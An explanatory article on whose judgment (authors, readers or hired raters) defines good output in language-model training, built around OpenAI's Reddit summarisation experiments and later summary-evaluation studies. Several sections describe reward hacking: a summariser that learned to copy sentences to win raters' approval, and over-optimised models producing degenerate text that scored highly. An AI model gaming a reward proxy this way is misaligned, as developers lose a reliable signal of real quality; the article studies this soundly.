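# Author intent, reader utility and rater preference as targets for training language models

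## Who writes, who asks, who reads and who rates

Author intent, reader utility and rater preference are three standards for judging the text that a language model produces. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is first trained on an enormous body of existing text, a stage called pretraining, after which it can continue a sentence but is bad at answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large pretrained model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences.

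Much of that further training relies on human judgment. People write example answers for the program to copy, or pick the better of two of its answers. Often these people did not write the material, did not ask for the output and have no use for it. The person who wrote the material, or the person who has to act on it, might have picked the other answer.

### The roles

The author is the person who wrote or made the content. The requester asks the model for an output, and is sometimes also the author. The reader is the person the output is for, who has to understand or use it. A rater judges outputs for pay or on request, and is not the author, requester or intended reader. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and instructs the raters.

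In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers made a similar list of the people whose preferences had influenced their training. They named the hired workers, themselves, the customers whose prompts they used, and to some extent those customers' own users. They included themselves because they wrote the workers' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The list does not include authors in the sense used here. The researchers did not claim that the workers, the customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

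The roles combine differently from case to case. A Reddit user who writes a long post and adds a one-line summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") is the author of both texts. Nobody requested the summary, and its readers are whoever happens to scroll past. If a research team later collects the post and has a model write a new summary, the team is the requester, the workers it hires are the raters, and the poster no longer has any part in the process.

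A student who pastes a sentence into ChatGPT and asks for a better one is both author and requester. This is common. In a usage study that National Review quotes, about two-thirds of the writing messages sent to ChatGPT were requests to modify the user's own text. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes real examples. One student wants another word for "lust" in a phrase about man's lust for war. Another doesn't want "improved" and asks for "worked" or something better. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) has a category for rewording requests, in which the student wants to change the tone, register or length but keep the meaning. The student is well placed to judge whether the meaning has changed, but the reader is the teacher who marks the essay and may never see the draft.

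A manufacturer might write a leaflet about a new medicine, and a hospital office might ask a model to put it into plainer words. The patient who receives the leaflet is only a reader. The patient has more at stake than either of them but has given the model no instructions.

A hired rater reads a question that someone else asked and two answers that a chatbot wrote, then clicks on the better answer. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and he describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes to learn from this kind of data. These users are requesters, not raters. Lambert leaves open whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, because people may reward a model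 for agreeing with them or flattering them.

A reader marks a sentence because it is of some use to him, while a rater is carrying out a task. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) argue that raters should not be treated as a sample of readers, because a crowdworker who receives the same instruction as the model is in effect running the model's prompt. They compared the sentences that models picked out of texts with the sentences that readers had marked. On a scale where zero is chance, two models from 2026 agreed with each other at +0.178, while the human level was +0.041. Part of that gap came from the procedure, since it halved when the models' choices were sampled in the same way as the readers'. The study measured models rather than hired workers, so it supports the argument about raters only indirectly.

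### Two ways of learning from people

The simpler way is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. The developer gathers human-written texts, known as references, and adjusts the model so that it gives each of them a higher probability. For a prompt x and a reference made of the pieces y₁, y₂, …, the training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model, at every step, finds the reference's next piece likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models in this way on Reddit posts, with the posters' own TL;DRs as references. They also set out what is wrong with the method. The loss makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless synonym, since both are simply departures from the reference. And it pushes the model towards every reference in the collection, including the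 careless ones.

Preference learning needs no model answer, only a choice between answers. Stiennon and colleagues sampled several summaries of each post, some from their models and some from the posters, and sent them out in pairs. Before comparing two summaries, the worker wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, which brought out ambiguities. The worker then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how surely. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Finally they used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to shift the summarising model towards summaries that earn high numbers. The quantity it maximised was

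R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the imitation model it started from. The subtracted term grows as the new model drifts away from the old one. It is there partly because the reward model's scores are only trustworthy for summaries resembling those it has already seen.

Imitation trains a model to reproduce one particular text, piece by piece. Preference learning works on whole responses and, as Lambert points out, also teaches the model what to avoid. It is practical too, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers now mostly use text from stronger models for imitation, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

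To get from choices to scores, reward models usually rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same score, each wins half the time. If A's score is higher by about 0.85, A wins 70% of the time. That percentage is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges choose one source's output over another's. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues placed theirs at the average score of the human-written summaries.

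Hired workers compared the summaries, so the r in this formula predicts which summaries hired workers prefer. If posters had made the comparisons, the same arithmetic would have produced a score for what posters like.

### Three standards and one post

An output meets the standard of author intent if it does what the author meant it to do. It meets the standard of reader utility if it leaves its reader better able to understand, decide or act, and the standard of rater preference if raters choose it over the alternatives.

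Much of the time one text would satisfy all three targets, but an example from Stiennon and colleagues shows that they can favor different texts even when the text is only a couple of lines long. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date tomorrow. He says he had a girlfriend for three years, but without any actual dating. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, where they held hands and danced a bit, so he doesn't see this as quite a standard first date. They plan to cycle for half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cold to swim. He is nervous and would like tips. The example includes three summaries of his account: his own, one from a model trained by imitation, and one from a model trained on raters' choices.

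| | Poster's own | Imitation model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of date | First "after 3 years in a relationship" | A date with a girl he met a few days ago | His "first ever", tomorrow |
| Where | The beach | The beach | Cycling to the beach |
| How he feels | "terrified" | Not mentioned | A bit nervous and excited |
| What he asks | What to bring and do | What to bring and do | Tips on what to do and bring |

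Author intent could favour the poster's own line. Of the three summaries, only his mentions the three-year relationship and uses "terrified", a stronger word than any he uses in the post, where he is "a bit scared". His reasons for these choices are a matter of speculation, because the researchers worked from a collection of old posts and did not ask him. Perhaps he was exaggerating to be funny, or wanted people to know how inexperienced he felt. He may equally have typed the line quickly and been happy to swap it for either of the others, in which case author intent would favour a machine's summary over his own.

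Reader utility depends on who is reading. Someone who sees only the poster's line could think he is just out of a long relationship and give the wrong advice. The imitation model's summary includes the fact that the two have only just met, which is probably what someone advising him on how to behave most needs to know. Someone advising him on what to pack would find it more useful to know about the bicycles. Stiennon and colleagues had in mind a reader who can read the summary but not the post. On Reddit, readers can see the post too, so a TL;DR may only need to help them decide whether to read it.

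Raters would probably choose the preference-trained model's version, which covers the most content and stays close to the wording of the post. This is also a guess, but some evidence supports it, since across the collection raters picked such models' summaries over the posters' own more often than not.

The raters' criteria mixed concern for the author with concern for the reader. Their instructions covered whether a summary has the essence of the post, is clear and "reader-friendly", is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is short, and keeps the style, with more weight on the items near the top. Purpose and style relate to the author, while clarity and brevity help the reader. Raters had to weigh all of these and give one verdict, so a win can't be traced to any one criterion. The verdicts were also meant to reflect the developers' judgment. Stiennon and colleagues defined their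 goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired workers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Standing in for the developer is one of three roles for raters that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Raters often disagree, and much of the technical literature is about how to handle this. In the Reddit project, two workers judging the same pair agreed 72% of the time. A developer can go with the majority or record the share of votes on each side, and Coyne argues that the right choice depends on what the votes are for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on how the developer sampled them and on the model and loss used to fit them, so the score does not represent a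 general "human preference". The same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains on the choices without a separate reward model.

All of that concerns how to combine the raters' votes. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three workers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, so the extra votes made the label more reliable. But even if every worker had chosen the same summary of the beach post, the poster, who had no vote, could still have preferred his own summary.

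The other question is whether an AI system faithfully serves its developer, or anybody. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command that runs from the company to "developers" (customers who build applications on its models) and then to users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, names faithfulness to human intent among five core values. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, application builders direct the model within them, and users direct its work subject to both.

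This order of precedence applies only to people who give instructions, and the patient with the leaflet and the man with the beach date give none. Even when someone does give an instruction, following it leaves a good deal undecided. One student writes "Make this sentence better", followed by a sentence about shooting hoops in the park as a child. A model can follow that instruction, and the student, the teacher and a hired rater may still disagree about whether the new sentence is better.

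## The Reddit experiment in which raters preferred the model to the author

The three summaries of the beach post come from an OpenAI experiment published in 2020. Its main result was that hired workers usually preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the author's own. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to show that a model trained on people's choices could outdo one trained to imitate human text, rather than to study authors. Posters' own TL;DRs were a convenient benchmark because Reddit held millions of them.

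### The collection

The collection dates from 2017, when a program searched Reddit for posts containing "TL;DR" in any of its many spellings. The program skipped posts by known bots, posts with more than one TL;DR and posts shorter than their own summaries, which left about three million pairs of post and summary. Syed, Völske and colleagues call the summaries noisy in *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (2019) and point out that nobody controlled what kind of summary a poster wrote.

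Some posters were joking. One wrote several paragraphs about the singer Emma Blackery, whose music brings the poster close to tears, and then summarized them as "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 duplicates from the collection, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts that mentioned suicide or graphic sex or were longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 287,790 posts. For the imitation stage, they also removed posts whose summaries were among the more profane or had fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. The lower limit would have excluded the seven-word summary about Emma Blackery. Of the remaining 123,169 posts, about two-thirds are about relationships. The length limits made it easier to compare posters' summaries fairly with the models', and the researchers had found that very short summaries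 were usually poor.

In 2019 raters still sometimes preferred the posters' summaries to a program's. Syed and colleagues ran a public competition in which crowd workers scored the posters' TL;DRs alongside the output of five summarising programs. The TL;DRs tied for first place with one program when workers saw all the summaries of a post together, and came first outright when workers saw one summary at a time. Even so, 122 of the workers' 300 comments on the TL;DRs were negative.

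### The model that copied

OpenAI's first attempt to train a summariser on raters' choices had a much more lopsided result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had workers at the labelling company Scale AI pick the best of four summaries about 60,000 times during the model's training. Workers then compared the finished model's summaries with the posters' own and preferred the model's 96% of the time.

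The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post, which it did 71% of the time. An even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the post, beat the posters' summaries 97% of the time and narrowly beat the model.

Under the workers' short instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense by itself, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. The instructions did not discourage copying, and a copied sentence is very likely to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate posters.

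This could explain why the model copied, but Ziegler and colleagues did not think it explained why workers liked copied text so much better than the posters' own summaries. They suspected that some workers were checking whether the summary appeared word for word in the post, which is quick to do. They concluded that the workers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. The researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time when choosing among four summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They report agreement between researchers and workers as 46% in one place and 38% in another.

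For the Emma Blackery post, the model skipped an opening line about YouTube and copied the next few sentences almost word for word. A stranger learns far more from those sentences than from the joke, but the poster didn't choose them as the summary.

### How the 2020 experiment ran

The team attributed the failure to poor data and changed how it managed workers. OpenAI says it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. New workers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept workers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Workers could ask questions in a chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls.

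The researchers then followed the sequence described earlier, starting with imitation, then collecting raters' choices, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning. The two main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Before seeing a post, workers wrote down what its summary seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". This briefly put them in the position of a reader who has only the summary. During reinforcement learning, which used the posts without their TL;DRs, the summariser generated a million summaries and the reward model scored them. The researchers then sent summaries from the new models back to the workers and retrained the reward model on all the choices collected so far.

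By the end they had 64,832 comparisons. In roughly 28,000 of them, one of the two summaries was a poster's.

The penalty for drifting away from the imitation model also discourages the summariser from settling on a single way of writing. The average of the logarithm in the formula for R given earlier, taken over the new model's own summaries, is called the KL divergence and measures the total drift. For the finished 6.7-billion-parameter model it was 14, which means that a typical summary was about a million times more likely to come from the new model than from the imitation model (e¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 million). Since β was 0.05, the penalty subtracted 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points of reward on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary that scores 0.7 points above another should win about two comparisons in three, so that much drift was worthwhile only if it brought fairly large improvements.

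### What the raters chose

Raters preferred the small preference-trained model's summary to the poster's own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for an imitation model ten times as large and about 70% for the larger preference-trained model.

Some of this was due to length. The workers tended to like longer summaries, and by OpenAI's account the models ended up writing the longest that the limit allowed. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the workers' choices:

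P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c · log(length of A / length of B))

Here s_A and s_B stand for the quality of each source of summaries, and c for how strongly workers favour longer summaries. If the two lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and only the difference in quality remains. By this calculation, the larger model still beat the posters about 65% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over an imitation model of the same size.

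The reward model favoured longer summaries even more than the workers did. The researchers had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. The larger reward model chose the improved summary about as often as people did when the edit made it longer. When the edit made it shorter, the model chose it about two-thirds of the time, compared with three-quarters for people.

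Correcting for length does not determine how long a summary should be. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage arbitrary. A worker judging summaries for someone who cannot see the post has reason to want every detail, while a poster whose TL;DR sits directly above or below the full text may want to give only the gist.

The workers also rated individual summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave the top overall score to 45% of summaries from the larger preference-trained model, 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size. The preference-trained models beat the imitation models on accuracy, coherence and coverage, with the largest gain in coverage. Across models, coverage scores correlated closely with overall scores. OpenAI cautioned that the posters' summaries were not of the highest possible quality. The researchers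 could not afford to test how carefully written human summaries, bought for the same money, would have compared.

### Pushing the score too far

The reward model only predicts what workers would choose. To find out how hard they could optimise against it before its predictions became useless, the researchers used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of summarisers with different drift penalties, and had workers compare the results with the posters' summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, workers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores ran opposite to the workers' preferences, a problem called over-optimisation.

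A 28-year-old man in San Jose wrote that he would like to learn gymnastics. The most heavily optimised model's summary of his post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and ends with swearing and a demand for a change of "policy". In the same model's summary of a post about a broken fridge, the landlord also "stubbornly postponees", and the last words are "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries keep the rough gist of each post.

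The pleas for help may have come from an error that the researchers found in another test. They took posters' summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one used for the over-optimised summaries, scored the version with the pointless question higher about two times in three. Much of the collection comes from advice forums, where such a question belongs, so the model could easily have learned to favour questions in general. The larger reward model did so only a quarter of the time.

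Later work put over-optimisation into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a stronger reward model took the place of human judges. The simplest case is "best-of-n", where the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this case *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a relation that amounts to

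true quality = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂KL

with KL for the drift and constants that depend on the reward model. The square root rises steeply at first and then flattens, while the subtracted term grows at a constant rate. Quality peaks where √KL = d₁ / 2d₂. At four times the drift of the peak, the two terms cancel and the entire gain has gone.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the same pattern with this method, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. Training without a comparison to the starting model is also risky. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way over-optimised severely at levels of drift that a smaller and a larger model had tolerated. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)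 reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but helps less with each round.

The textbook recommends testing the finished model on new human judgments, among other checks. This will expose a reward model that no longer predicts what raters want. But because the judgments come from raters, they won't show whether authors want something different.

### Whose idea of a good summary

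The raters were expected to match the researchers' opinion. On pairs of summaries from the small imitation model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Given the margins of error, the difference means little. In the final comparisons with posters' summaries, raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time. Researchers who had discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time.

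These figures are good evidence that the workers judged summaries as the researchers intended, but weaker evidence that the chosen summaries were independently better, because the team had selected and coached the workers for agreement with the researchers. Workers from the same pool also supplied both the training choices and the verdicts in the final test. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous", since a model can succeed at it by learning the habits of one particular workforce. They had been unhappy with a model that won 96% of the time against posters because they disagreed with their raters, while the 2020 team agreed with its raters and stood behind a model that won 70% of the time.

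The instructions had become much more detailed. Of the six criteria described earlier, the two that concern the poster, purpose and style, were listed fourth and sixth. No rule set how much each criterion counted. According to the instructions, workers would learn this "through practice and feedback on our website", and the feedback came from the researchers.

Author intent affected the coverage score, since a summary had to match the purpose of the post to score well. If the poster had asked for advice, for example, the summary should too. When the same workers judged summaries of news articles, the researchers told them to care less about matching the article's intent. For the Reddit posts, though, the workers were strangers who had to infer the poster's intent from the post. Their instructions included a glossary of Reddit slang, which the intended readers would hardly have needed.

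The researchers included reader utility by defining the task around an imagined reader who has the summary but not the post. They did not measure what any actual reader understood or went on to do.

One comparison that the researchers singled out as difficult shows how the criteria can favour different summaries. The post is by a woman who is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will cry and cause offence. She also has trouble with her bridal party, and says she isn't sure whether she wants advice or is just having a small rant. The first summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. The second covers only her fear that she will become a "blubbering baby", a phrase she uses twice, and offend her mother-in-law. Four workers chose the first and three the second. The researchers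 considered the first inaccurate, because she never quite says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and the second accurate but missing the essence of the post. If she posted mainly to express that fear, she might well have chosen the second.

The accuracy rule could also count against posters who knew more than they had written. An 18-year-old asks how to read his relationship with a girl he has been taking out. His own TL;DR says that feelings were "obviously mutual" and that they took it slow because of exams. A worker gave it full marks for coverage and coherence but only four out of seven for accuracy, the mark for a summary with at least one substantial claim that is missing from the post or contradicts it. His post does not say that the feelings were mutual, but he may have been adding something true from his own experience. The worker had no way to tell whether he had remembered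 it or made it up.

The researchers found a similar problem with news articles, where the reference summaries were highlights from the news sites. They looked at 20 cases in which workers had strongly preferred the first three sentences of the article to the highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for people who had already seen the headline, which the workers had not. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article. The researchers thought the workers' preferences were reasonable and doubted that highlights should be used as reference summaries. The highlights may still have served their original purpose at the top of a web page.

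Stiennon and colleagues call deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward". In OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for the smaller model, a document describing its uses and limits, the researchers write more cautiously that the decision "may seem straightforward" but rests on priorities and assumptions. They add that they "explicitly defined what a 'good' summary was" themselves. In both the card and its announcement of the results, OpenAI warns that the method cannot determine what a model ought to do. For tasks with more complex aims, Stiennon and colleagues recommend that people from the groups affected help to define good behaviour and work as raters.

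### The missing judges

By that principle, posters would be obvious candidates to judge summaries of their own posts, but Stiennon and colleagues report no comparison in which a poster did so. The 70% is therefore compatible with almost any opinion among the posters. As with the man with the beach date, we don't know which summaries they would have chosen, and some might have spotted mistakes about their own lives that no stranger could see. The experiment also can't show how many of the raters' choices went against something the poster had done intentionally rather than carelessly.

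One practical obstacle was that the posts were old and the researchers had only the text. Later research has mostly kept the text and replaced the workers with models as well. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the experiment with openly available models, two of which outperformed the small model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared their summaries with the posters'. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) replaces the human evaluators with a "golden" reward model, trained on the Reddit comparisons and a collection of chatbot conversations. On choices held back from its training, this model agreed with the human rater 75.2% of the time.

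## What a win over the human reference shows

Raters chose summaries from OpenAI's larger preference-trained model over the posters' own about 70% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the model summarises better than people do, but the win rate alone does not get that far. Written out, the argument is:

1. Judges prefer the model's text to the human reference.
2. The reference was a fair attempt at the same task.
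3. The judges could see what matters about the two texts.
4. So the model's text is better.

If "better" means preferred by raters, the first premise is enough. The other two premises must also hold to conclude that the model's text does more of what the author intended or is more useful to a reader. A judge of author intent also has to know what the author was trying to do, and a judge of reader utility has to know what readers need the text for.

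Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model can reach 70% by writing well or by facing a weak opponent. Suppose that a careful human summariser would beat the same posters 80% of the time. The model's 70% puts it 0.85 above the posters, the careful writer's 80% puts that writer 1.39 above them, and the model's chance of beating the careful writer is

σ(0.85 − 1.39) ≈ 0.37

The 80% figure is invented, but since the OpenAI experiment other researchers have paid people to write summaries and compared those with a model's.

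### Highlights, headlines and opening sentences

Most large collections of news summaries contain text written for another purpose. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja (2020), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language*, looked for a large collection with real abstracts, in any language, to train a summariser for Slovene news. They found none for news-length texts. CNN/Daily Mail, the most common English collection, uses the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites. Another uses headlines, a third uses descriptions from web page metadata, and a Slovak one joins the headline to the opening paragraph.

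In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate reference summaries and the output of ten language models. The summaries covered 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSum, a collection of BBC news. Workers marked each summary as faithful to the article (1) or not (0), and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The XSum references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness and 3.00 for relevance. Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model further trained to follow instructions, averaged 0.97 and 4.28.

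The way the XSum dataset was built is a likelier explanation than BBC journalists misreporting their own stories most of the time. An XSum reference is the bold introduction at the top of a BBC article, and the standard version of the dataset removes it from the article. One of the remaining texts begins, "The former Tottenham player, 29, is the Spanish club's first signing since Neymar left". A reader of the BBC site would already know the player and the club from the introduction. If the introduction also gave the transfer fee and the rest of the article didn't, a judge comparing the two could mark the fee as invented.

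CNN/Daily Mail references have a different problem. The one for an article about a £140,000 handbag starts with a "rare tote" and mentions the brand, Hermes, only in its last sentence, which is about Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham. This would have been clear as three bullet points beside the article, but it looks incoherent when run together as a paragraph.

Such references can also worsen the output of a model that learns from them. When Zhang and colleagues gave Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

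### Summaries written to order

Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers, mostly to establish a fair human baseline. The writers had experience with work such as blog posts and product descriptions, and had passed a trial round. They summarised articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, and earned $4 per summary, each of which took 12 to 15 minutes. Because length can sway judges, the researchers matched the lengths of the human and model summaries. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so they had to ask it for 25 words to get 50.

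| | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's summaries looked far better than the original human-written references, but about as good as the freelancers' summaries. When six annotators each compared 100 pairs of model and freelancer summaries directly, without knowing which was which, they liked the two equally overall.

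The model and the writers tied even though their summaries were quite different. The model stitched together passages from the article, in copied stretches that averaged about twelve words, while the writers paraphrased and their copied stretches averaged about two. Each annotator fairly consistently preferred one kind of summary, and these preferences cancelled out. The annotators' agreement was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With six different annotators, the model might have won or lost.

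One of the six judges had also been one of the writers. This person paraphrased heavily when writing summaries but chose the model's summary in 57% of 100 pairs. That is close to an even split, so it is weak evidence of a preference for copied text. But it does suggest that people don't necessarily prefer summaries written the way they write their own.

For Reddit posts, the best evidence comes from *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether people summarise better when they start from a draft. Seventy-two freelancers with a background in writing, journalism or communication each worked on ten texts, either XSum articles or posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories. A third of them wrote summaries from scratch, a third edited a summary generated by the model Pegasus, and a third edited the existing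 human reference. Mechanical Turk workers then rated all the versions on a seven-point scale, using criteria adapted from the OpenAI experiment.

On Reddit, the workers rated Pegasus above the posters' own TL;DRs (p = .02, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in fifty if there were no real difference). On the news articles, they rated Pegasus below the journalists' introductions, also with p = .02. Pegasus won on Reddit without OpenAI's methods. It was trained by imitation, including on TL;DRs from the same collection.

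The summaries that freelancers wrote from scratch got the highest ratings on both kinds of text. The model's summaries were rated higher than those by people who had lived through the events, but lower than those by strangers who spent an average of about three and a half minutes on each post. In one post, a tourist at a pirate show asks a bearded, tattooed man for a photo, and the man, who is actually another audience member, starts cursing. Pegasus's summary and an edited version both call him a pirate. The freelancer who started from scratch captured the point of the story, writing that the family "accidentally mistook a shabbily dressed audience member for a secret pirate actor".

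Unlike the posters, the strangers had a list of the qualities that make a good summary, based on the one the judges used, and had studied examples of good and bad summaries. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the strangers knowing how the summaries would be judged. A few of the editors also disliked the posters' way of writing, and one who found the "casual writing style confusing" rewrote the TL;DRs to personal taste.

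On XSum, the two studies contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Pegasus, and their workers scored it above the BBC introductions for faithfulness, coherence and relevance, but Lai and colleagues' workers preferred the introductions. The studies used different articles, scales and ways of screening workers, any of which could explain the disagreement. How good a reference looks can therefore depend on the evaluation procedure.

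A fair reference does not make a comparison informative if the model is weak. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) used summaries of 63 news articles written by three Norwegians with training in journalism or media. Volunteer colleagues of the researchers compared each of these summaries with a model's, and the humans won 138 comparisons and lost 8. But the nine models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them without examples in the prompt. Some outputs copied the article or began by repeating the instructions, others repeated one sentence more than ten times, and one included an invented quotation. The result confirms that the commissioned summaries were good, but it is almost no evidence of how larger models would have done.

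Careless references can still be useful. A website deciding whether to put machine summaries above its users' posts has no freelancers to write better summaries. Its readers would otherwise get the users' TL;DRs, so it helps to know that judges prefer the machine's version. This justifies comparing a model with existing text, but not describing the result as a win over human ability.

### Trained writers and general readers

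Even with a fair reference, the result can depend on who is judging. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this with fiction and literary non-fiction in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all Master of Fine Arts (MFA) candidates. They paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Alice Munro, Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney. For each passage, the writers received twenty excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in it, and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions.

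The MFA writers and 516 college graduates recruited online judged the passages, and no writer judged their own. Both groups were raters, since they were paid to choose between passages they had no other reason to read, though Chakrabarty and colleagues call them readers. They saw only the two passages when judging writing quality, but also saw the famous author's original passage when judging style.

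In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. This is the imitation described earlier, but with Rooney or Murakami as the reference instead of a Reddit user. The median cost was $81 per author. The training material did not include the test passages.

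The study gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. It divides the odds that judges pick the AI passage by the odds that they pick the human one. If the AI's win rate is p, this comes to

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

so the ratio of 0.13 for the MFA judges' view of quality in the first round is a win rate of about 27%, not 12%. Converted in this way, the results are:

| AI win rate | MFA writers | General readers |
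|---|---|---|
| Quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Style, trained on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

In the first round, the two groups disagreed about whether the humans or the AI wrote better. Testing only one group would have produced a clear win for the humans or for the AI, depending on the group. After the extra training, both groups preferred the AI, and the general readers did so by a larger margin.

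The judges' explanations help account for the split. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons given by an earlier group of 131 general readers and by the MFA writers. General readers liked passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, what a character's actions revealed, and whether an image added anything. One general reader of an imitation of David Foster Wallace asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, so the reader was penalising the passage for imitating him as the task required.

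This doesn't show that the MFA writers were right. They agreed with each other much more than the general readers did (0.41 against 0.08 for quality in the first round, on a scale similar to alpha), but they had also been through similar programmes and may have learned the same tastes. Their opposition to AI writing also depended partly on habits of the models that training could remove. A commercial AI detector recognised 97% of the first-round AI passages but only 3% of those from the book-trained models. In the first round, the more machine-like the detector rated a passage, the less likely MFA judges were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. The effect was much weaker after the extra training. General readers had not penalised detectable passages even before the extra training.

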